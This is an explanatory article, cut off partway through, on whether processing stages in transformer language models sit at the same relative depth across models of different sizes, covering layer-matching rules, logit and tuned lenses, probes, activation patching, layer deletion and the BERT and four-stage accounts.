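# Do processing stages sit at the same relative depth in different transformers?

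## Layers, relative depth and three ways to match layers between models

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes every token through a stack of layers that share one design but have their own trained weights. The number of layers varies between models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, which have 32, 80 and 126 layers respectively. Researchers have often reported that a given kind of processing, such as recalling a fact, happens about the same fraction of the way up the stack in different models. If they are right, a finding about layer 12 of one model carries over to a particular layer of another. But researchers have used this description for several different claims, some much easier to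 satisfy than others.

### What a layer does

The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which gives a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer takes this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

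A layer makes two such additions. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and it is the only place where one token's vector can affect another's. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) works on each token separately. If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, the two steps, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out in slightly different notation, are

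h′ = h + attention(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard length before the sublayer uses it; the older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean. Only the sublayer's input goes through this rescaling, while h itself travels on unscaled.

Some models vary this design, but one block is still one layer in all of them. In some, both sublayers take the same h as input, and the layer adds their outputs together. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP with several, as Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, but the block still repeats, 61 times in DeepSeek V3.

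After the last layer, the output head normalises the vector once more, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since the layers only add to the residual stream, the vector has the same width after every layer. An experimenter can therefore skip a layer, or apply the output head after a middle layer, and still get a prediction.

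### Relative depth and stages

The relative depth of a layer is its position divided by the number of layers, so the embedding is at 0 and the output of the last layer is at 1. Layer 12 of 32 has a relative depth of 12/32, or 0.375.

Researchers number layers differently. Csordás and colleagues start from 0, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth block. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from 1. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Qwen-7B with 33 layers although it has 32 blocks, apparently because it counts the embedding output as a layer. An error of one layer shifts relative depth by about 0.03 in a 32-layer model and by 0.0125 in an 80-layer model. This is too small to affect a dispute over whether a stage sits one third or two thirds of the way up, but it matters if someone reports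 that two models agree to within a few hundredths.

A bigger model doesn't always have more layers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 28 layers for both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, but 36 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

A stage is a contiguous run of layers in which one kind of processing dominates. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) attributes the term "stages of inference" to Vedang Lad and colleagues. Every layer runs the same two operations, and nothing in the architecture marks where one stage ends, so any specialization among the layers comes from training. A stage boundary is therefore the layer at which a chosen measurement shows one kind of processing giving way to the next, and a different measurement may put it elsewhere.

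### Three matching rules

Suppose layer 12 of a 32-layer model does something interesting, and we want to find the layer that does the same thing in an 80-layer model. There are three simple rules for guessing which layer it is, and each corresponds to a different view of what the 48 extra layers do.

Layers in a shallower and a deeper model could correspond in three ways, depending on where the extra layers go. If working out what the input says takes a fixed number of steps regardless of the model's depth, the extra layers come after those steps, and matching layers have the same index counted from the input. If forming the output takes a fixed number of steps, the extra layers come before them, and matching layers are the same distance from the output. If the deeper model does everything in smaller steps, every stage grows in proportion, and matching layers are at the same fraction of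 the stack.

| Rule | Match for layer l of L in a model with L′ layers | Layer 12 of 32, carried to 80 layers | Relative depth there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index from the input | l | 12 | 0.15 |
| Same distance from the output | l + (L′ − L) | 60 | 0.75 |
| Same fraction of the stack | l × L′/L | 30 | 0.375 |

The answers differ this widely partly because of the example chosen. When two models have the same number of layers, the rules coincide, so comparing the two 28-layer Qwen models can't show which rule is correct. Layers near the ends are not much more useful, because two of the rules give similar answers there. For layer 2 of 32, the same-index rule gives layer 2 and the same-fraction rule gives layer 5. For layer 30, the same-fraction rule gives layer 75 and the same-distance rule gives layer 78.

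All three rules also keep the layers in order. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) cites the familiar finding that lower layers handle syntax, middle layers meaning and final layers the output. On that basis, it treats a layer at 75% depth in a 32-layer model (layer 24) as the functional counterpart of one at 75% depth in an 80-layer model (layer 60). The finding about order would be just as true if the counterpart were layer 24 or layer 72, so matching layers by relative depth needs separate evidence.

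Some evidence supports matching layers by relative depth. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared a 12-layer version of the transformer Pythia with Mamba, a 24-layer language model with a different architecture. It paired individual features, which are interpretable components extracted from each model's activations. A feature in layer l of Pythia usually had its partner around layer 2l of Mamba, rather than at layer l, as the same-index rule predicts, or layer l + 12, as the same-distance rule predicts. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), transformers trained at several depths on the same data showed the same pattern of similarity between layers, stretched over however many layers there were. Below some minimum depth, the predictions got worse.

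Engineers have needed layer maps for longer than this, and their results are more mixed. One use is distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. *TinyBERT* (2019) tested all three rules by training a 4-layer student on the 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer. Spacing the student's targets evenly (layers 3, 6, 9 and 12) gave the best score on every task compared. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the student scored 50.8, against 38.5 with the bottom four layers as targets and 35.9 with the top four. This is only weak evidence of where the same process would sit in two models trained separately, because the student is trained to copy whichever layers the researchers choose, and evenly spaced targets cover more of the teacher than four neighbouring layers do. *Improving Task-Agnostic BERT Distillation with Layer Mapping Search* (2020) used an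 automatic search to find maps that beat all three rules. Its map for a 4-layer student gave the first two layers no target and matched the other two to layers 5 and 10.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) presents a method for feeding one language model's stored attention data into another. It considers both the same-fraction rule and the same-distance rule, and chooses the same-distance rule because it is simpler and did slightly better in the paper's experiments.

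When two models have different layer counts, a rule that matches each layer to a single partner can't be quite right. An 80-layer model has two and a half layers for each layer of a 32-layer one. The usual same-fraction rule, as given in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026), rounds down, so it matches layers 30, 31 and 32 of the deeper model to layer 12 of the shallower one. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) also finds empirically that a layer of a shallow network often corresponds to several neighbouring layers of a deeper one.

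### The mixed case

The three ways of matching can also hold in different parts of the same stack. Reading the input and forming the output might each take a fixed number of layers, with only the middle stretching. If the first four and last four layers match one to one, the 24 layers between them in the shallower model spread over 72 in the deeper one, three for each. Layer 2 then matches layer 2, layer 30 matches layer 78, and layer 12, which is eight layers into the middle, matches layer 4 + 8 × 3 = 28. Matching by relative depth would put layer 12 at layer 30 instead, a difference small enough that a coarse measurement would miss it.

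The difference is easy to see when the fixed ends are longer. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral 7B, which has 32. The early layers appeared to match almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers were heavily compressed in the smaller. They suggest that a model of any size has to parse its input, and that the first 15 to 20 layers therefore correspond with little compression. Taken literally, this matches Mistral's layer 12 to Llama's layer 12. That seems to conflict with their broader conclusion that the best-matching layers never stray far from proportion, which would match it to about layer 30. Both claims describe patterns across whole grids of layer pairs, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the two may be easier to reconcile than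 this one example makes them seem. Still, the mixed case remains a plausible alternative to the same-fraction rule.

### Four claims of rising strength

So far "matching" has meant doing the same job. Two layers can be alike in more demanding ways, and it helps to separate four claims about a pair of models:

1. The same stages come in the same order.
2. The boundaries between stages fall at the same fractions of the stack.
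3. Matching layers arrange inputs alike: texts that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other.
4. Matching layers use the same coordinates, so that the seventh number in the vector means the same thing in both.

Processing stages can occur in the same order in different models but at different relative depths. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how twelve models from eight families assemble a word from its pieces. In all twelve, attention first carries information from one piece to another, and the MLPs then combine it. The depth at which this happens follows one of two patterns, depending on how the model encodes token positions.

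A processing stage can sit at the same relative depth within a family of models but at different relative depths across families. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) measured how well linguistic features account for the activations in each layer of 43 models. The fit peaked in the middle layers, at a similar relative depth in small and large models of the same family but at different depths in different families. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), answers to questions about kinship became readable from around two thirds of the way up in every model, but the exact depth varied between model families, so whether the models agree depends on how wide a margin one allows.

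Wolfram and Schein give an example of two layers arranging inputs alike. They took one news text and used the activations at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B to find its ten nearest neighbours among 2,047 others. Seven of those ten were also among the text's ten nearest neighbours at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, where chance would give about 0.05. None of them were at layer 30 of the Llama model, so the neighbours are not simply obvious from the text. The two layers with similar neighbours sit at different fractions of their models' depth, 10/32 (0.31) and 20/42 (0.48), so similar arrangement does not by itself establish the same-fraction rule.

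The step from arrangement to coordinates is the largest, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt it. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream without changing the model's output. If Q is a rotation, multiplying the embeddings and everything the sublayers add by Q turns the residual stream h into Qh. Rotation preserves length, so norm(Qh) = Q norm(h). If we also replace each matrix W that takes its input from the stream with WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the sublayer computes WQᵀQ norm(h) = W norm(h), as before.

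In two dimensions, a quarter turn takes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3). This preserves all distances and angles between inputs. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. It would get 3 from the first coordinate in one model and −4 in the other, even though the two models give identical answers to every prompt.

The proof covers only the plainer form of normalisation, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert LayerNorm models by folding the extra steps into neighbouring weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the proof fails in models that normalise a sublayer's output and rescale each coordinate before adding it to the stream. In practice, some individual coordinates do turn out to be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to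 Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. But even if coordinates matter within a model, nothing makes the seventh coordinate of one training run correspond to the seventh of another, and the idea of shared coordinates does not make sense between models of different widths.

A monitor is a probe that flags something like a wrong answer or unsafe content while a model is in use. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) note that a new model can require the monitor's owner to collect labelled activations, choose a layer, and fit and validate a new probe. Shared fractions of depth would help only with choosing the layer. A shared arrangement might let the owner reuse the old probe after some translation between the two models. Only shared coordinates would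 let the owner copy the probe unchanged.

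## How the depth of a process is measured

Comparing the depth of a process in two models requires locating it in each, and the common methods use different criteria. Suppose the process is recalling that Lyon is in France. The fact is decodable at a layer if a classifier can read "France" from the activations there. It is used at that layer if changing those activations would change the answer. It is expressed if the model would predict "France" as the next token if it stopped at that layer. Methods based on these criteria can give very different depths, even for one prompt in one model.

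### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens measures what is expressed. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace it to a 2020 analysis of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Write h for the residual stream after layer l, and W for the matrix in the output head. Every later layer only adds to the stream, so the model's actual scores for the next token are

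scores = W · norm(h + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens leaves out the additions:

logit lens = W · norm(h)

The researcher converts these scores into probabilities, repeats the calculation at every layer, and tracks the rank of the token that the model finally predicts. The researcher can also track the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, which measures in bits how far apart the two are and is zero when they are identical. In GPT-2, the distributions approach the final one fairly steadily across the layers.

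Information can be present in a layer even when the logit lens can't find it. The lens leaves out what later layers add, which amounts to assuming that those additions average zero. If the later layers always add some constant vector, the output head depends on it, and its output is distorted when that vector is missing. The directions that represent a feature also drift from layer to layer, while the head fits only the last layer. On a passage that Belrose and colleagues fed to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, about two thirds of the way up. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Anyone comparing GPT-2 with GPT-Neo by this method would find that GPT-Neo forms its prediction much later, but at least part of the gap would come from the lens.

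Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, inserts a trained adjustment for each layer:

tuned lens = W · norm(Ah + b)

Here A is a square matrix and b a vector. Training adjusts only A and b, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. This largely removes the logit lens's bias towards some tokens over others, which in GPT-Neo-2.7B was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. As a causal check, the researchers found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens and erased them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

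But the tuned lens can err in the opposite direction, by giving the answer too early. Because A is trained to reproduce the final prediction, it can learn some of the computation that later layers perform. If layer 10 represents the city and the later layers map the city to its country, A may learn part of that mapping. An early answer from the tuned lens then shows that a linear map could get the answer from layer 10, so the answer is closer to being decodable there than to being expressed.

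The two lenses can give quite different results for the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the tuned lens's top prediction at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. The logit lens's top predictions were mostly outside the 1,000 most common tokens. To check whether training had biased the tuned lens, they retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent early prediction, so they concluded that the pattern comes from the activations, not the lens.

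### Probes and control tasks

A probe measures what is decodable. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label from them:

predicted label = softmax(Ah + b)

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. The researcher now fits A and b to the labels rather than to the model's output, and tests the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. Repeating the procedure for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

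High accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning more than anything the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a deliberately meaningless version of the same task. In the real task, the probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define

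selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

ELMo is a language model older than BERT that has two recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe far better at memorising.

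Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With the linear probe, Hewitt and Liang got these results:

| Activations from | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than layer 2, but layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its part of speech. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. The untrained network also scores 96.3%, so a high score means little by itself.

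*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe scored 74.48% on a random-label task. Its selectivity would therefore have been the lowest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective probe. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain anything relevant to random labels. When the label depends on the word, activations that identify the word are relevant. Low selectivity is therefore better interpreted as a sign that we can't tell what the probe is relying on, which is the interpretation given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability.

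The original design also suits single words better than whole sentences, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted it for probes trained to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

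Even a perfect control wouldn't show that the model uses the property a probe decodes. Belinkov's review describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained linear probes for a property, such as part of speech, and projected out the directions the probes used. Removing a property that had been easy to decode didn't necessarily affect the model's predictions much. But in another experiment, shifting activations in the direction a probe indicated made a model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Finding out whether a model uses a decodable property therefore requires an intervention.

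### Activation patching

Activation patching is such an intervention. The researcher chooses two prompts with different answers, runs the model on the source prompt and saves the activation at one layer and one token. The model then processes the target prompt, but with the saved activation substituted at that layer, and the remaining layers run as usual. A common measure of the effect is

effect = P(source answer, with the patch) − P(source answer, without it)

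The researcher repeats this at every layer.

Gupta and colleagues patched the final-token activation from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but when they patched a late one it answered "positive" or "negative", even though neither was an option. The layer where one kind of answer replaces the other is a stage boundary, and finding it requires no lens or probe.

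A patch measures different things depending on which token the researcher patches. At the final token, patching the last layer always works because it replaces the vector that the output head turns into the answer, so the informative layer is the earliest one where the patch takes effect. At an earlier token, such as the name of a city, the patch works in the early layers and stops working once the model has copied the needed information about the city to later tokens. The informative layers there are the ones where the effect fades.

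If a patch at the city's token changes the answer at an early layer, that doesn't show that the model looks up the country there. Replacing Lyon with Osaka at layer 2 makes the model answer "Japan" because the patch carries over everything the vector holds about Osaka, but the model may not look up the country until layer 15. A patch can also mix two prompts in a way that never occurs in ordinary use. Causal tracing, the form of patching behind well-known claims about where models recall facts, has both problems.

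### Deleting and swapping layers

Layer deletion skips a layer, whereas patching replaces its contents. A layer normally receives the stream h, adds F(h) to it, and passes on h + F(h). When the layer is deleted, h passes on unchanged. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time, using a million tokens of text. They measured the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the altered model's, and how often the top token stayed the same. They also swapped neighbouring layers, running layer l + 1 before layer l, to test how much the order matters.

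A large effect from deleting a layer doesn't necessarily mean that something important happens in that layer. Deleting the first layer gives all the others inputs unlike those in training, so the damage includes their errors as well as the loss of the first layer's computation. Deletion also removes any constant vector that the layer adds. Researchers can avoid this by substituting the layer's average output, but Lad and colleagues chose plain deletion to keep the comparison with swapping consistent.

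A small effect is also ambiguous, because models have parallel routes to the same prediction, and later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Whether the effect is large or small, deletion measures how much a layer matters to the output, not what it does. Lad and colleagues needed lenses, attention patterns and earlier probing results to name the stages that deletion suggested.

### One fact at three depths

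Suppose a 40-layer model is completing "Lyon is in the country of". A researcher trains a probe on thousands of other cities to predict the country from the activation at the city's name. On cities left out of its training data, the probe reaches 80% accuracy at layer 8, a relative depth of 0.2, and from that layer on it predicts "France" for Lyon.

Next, the researcher replaces the activation at "Lyon" with one from a prompt about Osaka. If the replacement is made at layer 18 or earlier, the model answers "Japan". From layer 22 on, it has no effect, because attention has already carried the information needed for the answer to the final token. The midpoint is layer 20, so the researcher places the use of the fact at a relative depth of 0.5.

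Finally, the logit lens at the final token shows "France" in first place only from layer 32, or 0.8.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different quantities. A 0.2 from a probe in one model and a 0.8 from a logit lens in another therefore don't show that the models differ. If both methods gave 0.5, the match would be a coincidence, though it would be harder to notice the mistake of treating it as agreement. A test of whether stages keep their relative depth has to use the same measure, on the same kind of token, in both models.

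### Thresholds and flat curves

Using the same measure isn't enough either, because a depth read off a curve also depends on where one draws the line. Suppose the probe in the example has the following accuracies on 1,000 unseen cities:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55 | 80 | 88 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 |

The depth is 0.2 if "decodable" means 80% accuracy, 0.4 if it means 90%, and 0.5 if it means the highest accuracy of any layer.

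A fixed threshold also makes a process appear earlier in models that score higher overall. If a second 40-layer model scored five points higher at every layer, it would pass 90% by layer 12 instead of layer 16, even though the two curves have the same shape. Setting the threshold at a fixed share of each model's rise from its lowest to its highest score would remove this difference.

The best layer is the least reliable choice here. With 1,000 test cities, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Layers 16, 20 and 24 are within 0.6 points of one another, so a new sample of cities could easily move the peak to any of them, at a relative depth anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Testing every layer on the same cities reduces the noise in the comparison, but rarely enough to settle gaps this small. Flat stretches like this are expected because each layer adds to a stream that it leaves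 mostly unchanged. Belrose and colleagues found that an adjustment trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. Reporting every layer that scores close to the best would be more useful.

Depth measured with a lens also depends on whether we count the first time a token reaches some rank or the last. Gupta and colleagues mainly use the first crossing, which is the earliest layer at which the eventual prediction enters, for example, the top ten. This favours common words, because a lens that keeps predicting "the" in the early layers will sometimes match the final prediction by chance. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of the first layer's predictions that are among the ten most common tokens change by the end. So they also measured the last crossing, after which the token stays within that rank. The last crossing is always at least as deep as the first, but using it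 didn't change the broad pattern, and function words such as "the" still settled before nouns and verbs.

A strict threshold can place the boundary too late, as a comparison with their patching experiment shows. They also located the boundary with the tuned lens, defining it as the earliest layer at which all the top-ranked tokens are valid options. For the multiple-choice question, the top four had to be A, B, C and D. The lens agreed well with patching in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but placed the boundary too late in Llama 3 8B. Near the boundary, that model also ranked "neutral" highly on the sentiment question, and sometimes a lower-case letter on the multiple-choice question, and a single invalid token was enough to fail the test.

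### The BERT pipeline

These problems run through the best-known early claim about stages. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT works in the same order as older language software, which first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the grammar, then worked out meaning. They trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Instead of probing one layer at a time, they gave each probe a weighted mixture of all the layers:

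mixture = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

The weights s are positive, add up to 1 and are learned along with the probe, and γ is a learned scale. The centre of gravity is then the average layer, weighted by s:

centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + … + L × s_L

In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech had the lowest centre, followed in order by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). The 12-layer BERT-base showed roughly the same order at roughly the same relative depths, as the same-fraction rule predicts. Tenney and colleagues call this a stretching effect.

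As a second measure, they let the probe see only layers 0 to l and recorded how much its score improved with each added layer. If Δ is the improvement at layer l, the expected layer is

expected layer = sum of (l × Δ) / sum of Δ, taken over layers 1 to L

The expected layer and the mixing weights agreed on the order of the stages but not on their depth. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to easy examples, which the model can solve in early layers using simple cues. If so, adding easy examples to a test would lower its expected layer without any change to the model.

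Another weakness of the centre of gravity is that different weightings can give the same value. The centre is 12 whether a probe weights layers 0 to 24 equally or puts half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 20. The weights for two of the tasks, both about meaning, were close to uniform, so their centres don't identify a particular place in the network. The single number is easier to repeat, but Tenney and colleagues also reported how uneven the weights were for each task, which shows where this problem arises.

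The order also did not hold for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place. They switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the layers where they could detect that Toronto was the one being beaten. Meaning therefore helped to settle what kind of entity "toronto" was, a decision that supposedly comes earlier.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis in Dutch with two 12-layer models: BERTje, trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on 104 languages. Both showed roughly the same order of tasks, but the weights for multilingual BERT always peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's. Because the models have the same number of layers, layer count cannot explain the difference. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT has to start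 turning its abstractions back into particular words sooner because it covers so many languages and has such a large vocabulary.

They also found that depth varies within a single task. On part-of-speech tagging, the probes at every layer of both models all gave the right answer for 85% of words, so the shape of the curve depended on the remaining 15%. Among those, the probes could identify nouns early and kept getting better at verbs for longer, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

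Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, judged the evidence for separate layers of syntax and meaning inconclusive. Their own probe also accounted for a token's position, the training round and the random seed, and they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth.

According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), this line of work was largely abandoned because its methods couldn't disentangle their results, and it was rarely extended beyond BERT. But *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared the geometry of activations in newer models, without relying on the older probes, and partly confirmed that syntax comes before meaning.

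The evidence still supports a loose order, on average, in what probes can decode. The stretching effect holds between two English BERT models of different depths, but it can't be a general law of relative depth, because two models of equal depth trained on different text peak at different layers. None of the BERT probing shows when a model uses syntax or meaning, a limit that Tenney and colleagues stated.

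## The four-stage account and the evidence from deleting layers

Lad and colleagues used the damage from deleting and swapping layers, rather than probes alone, to propose that models process text in four stages.

The first version of their paper covered GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, a family of small models from Microsoft. The later version added Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, for a total of sixteen models with 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swapping results come from the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models.

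The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions when a layer was deleted or swapped with a neighbor, without retraining, but the damage varied greatly by layer. In every model, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the output, leaving the probability spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, although GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. The middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping hurt less than deleting, so a middle layer evidently still does something useful when it runs one place too early or too late.

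### The four stages

| Stage | Proposed function | Main signature | Approximate place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion does severe damage; attention goes to nearby tokens | First few layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from the context | Probes improve, while the logit lens stays undecided | Up to about the midpoint |
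| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear; the lens's output narrows | From about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons take over; MLP outputs grow | Roughly the last tenth |

A tokenizer often splits an uncommon word such as "refurbishments" into pieces, and detokenization puts them back together. If early layers do this, their attention should go mainly to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues found that it does, and that attention becomes less local with depth. They also looked at individual attention heads, which have separate weights and run in parallel within an attention sublayer. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. The head doesn't do this when the same number of tokens don't form a word.

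Part of the evidence for feature engineering comes from a probe that classifies whether a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. The probe's accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls. In the early and middle layers, the logit lens still spreads its probability over many tokens, so the word's meaning can be decoded well before the logit lens shows a clear prediction.

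The last two stages rest largely on counts of two kinds of neuron. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying w by the output head's matrix W gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary:

direct effect = W · w

Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and barely change the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the model and are densest at about 85% of its depth. They become less common in the last tenth, where suppression neurons outnumber them.

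"Ensembling" is the idea that many neurons jointly support a prediction. To test it, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The information is therefore spread over many neurons, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model combines them as the probe does. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it is trained on this one question, while the model has to predict every token.

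Sharpening has more direct support, because the researchers tested it by changing the model. They took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. Repeating a block in the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident. Repeating layers 80 to 90% of the way up also improved benchmark scores.

The midpoint boundary is less secure. The neuron counts and the logit lens both rely on the output head, so they are not independent evidence for it. A neuron in an early layer might promote a token by writing a signal that a later layer converts into a prediction, and neither method would detect this. The density of prediction and suppression neurons also varies between model families. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, five to eight times the densities in GPT-2. A fixed density threshold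 would therefore put the start of ensembling earlier in Phi.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate. Several stages can share a layer, and the curves average over many tokens, which may each be processed differently. They also don't isolate what causes the differences between models. Their evidence for a common order across five model families is fairly good, but locations such as "around the midpoint" are too loose to show that the boundaries fall at the same relative depth.

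### Detokenization in GPT-2's weights

Attention patterns depend on the text an experimenter chooses. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) avoided this dependence in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* by looking for detokenization in the weights of GPT-2's first attention sublayer, without running the model.

GPT-2 represents a token at position i as the sum of a vector e for the token and a vector p for the position. After normalisation, which divides by a number σ, the input to the first layer is

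xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) / σᵢ

A head decides how much token i should attend to an earlier token j from a score of the form

score = xᵢ M xⱼ + b xⱼ

where the matrix M and the vector b come from the head's weights. Substituting the first equation into the second gives six terms. One of them, eᵢ M eⱼ divided by σᵢσⱼ, depends on which two tokens are involved and, apart from the scaling, not on where they are. Two others depend on position in the same way.

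The token term gives high scores to tokens that belong together. For the token "iens", "sap" scores highest of all the tokens in the vocabulary as the earlier token in two of the twelve heads, which gives "sapiens". For "Jackson", one head ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" at the top. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token term separates real pairs from other tokens. The best head had an AUROC of 0.88 and the worst 0.29, so only some heads separate them well. The position terms favour nearby tokens whatever the text is, so together the two effects direct attention to tokens that are both related and close.

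This is strong evidence that GPT-2 has the mechanisms for detokenization in its first layer. It also complicates one detail of Lad and colleagues' four-stage account, which treats the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. But the analysis covers only that layer, so it can't show where the stage ends. It also covers only GPT-2, an old model that uses learned position vectors. Most newer models encode position differently, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that the depth at which models assemble words depends on how they encode position.

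### A three-stage alternative

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide the layers differently. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B reasoning problems in five languages and used cosine similarity to compare the activations at the last token of each prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

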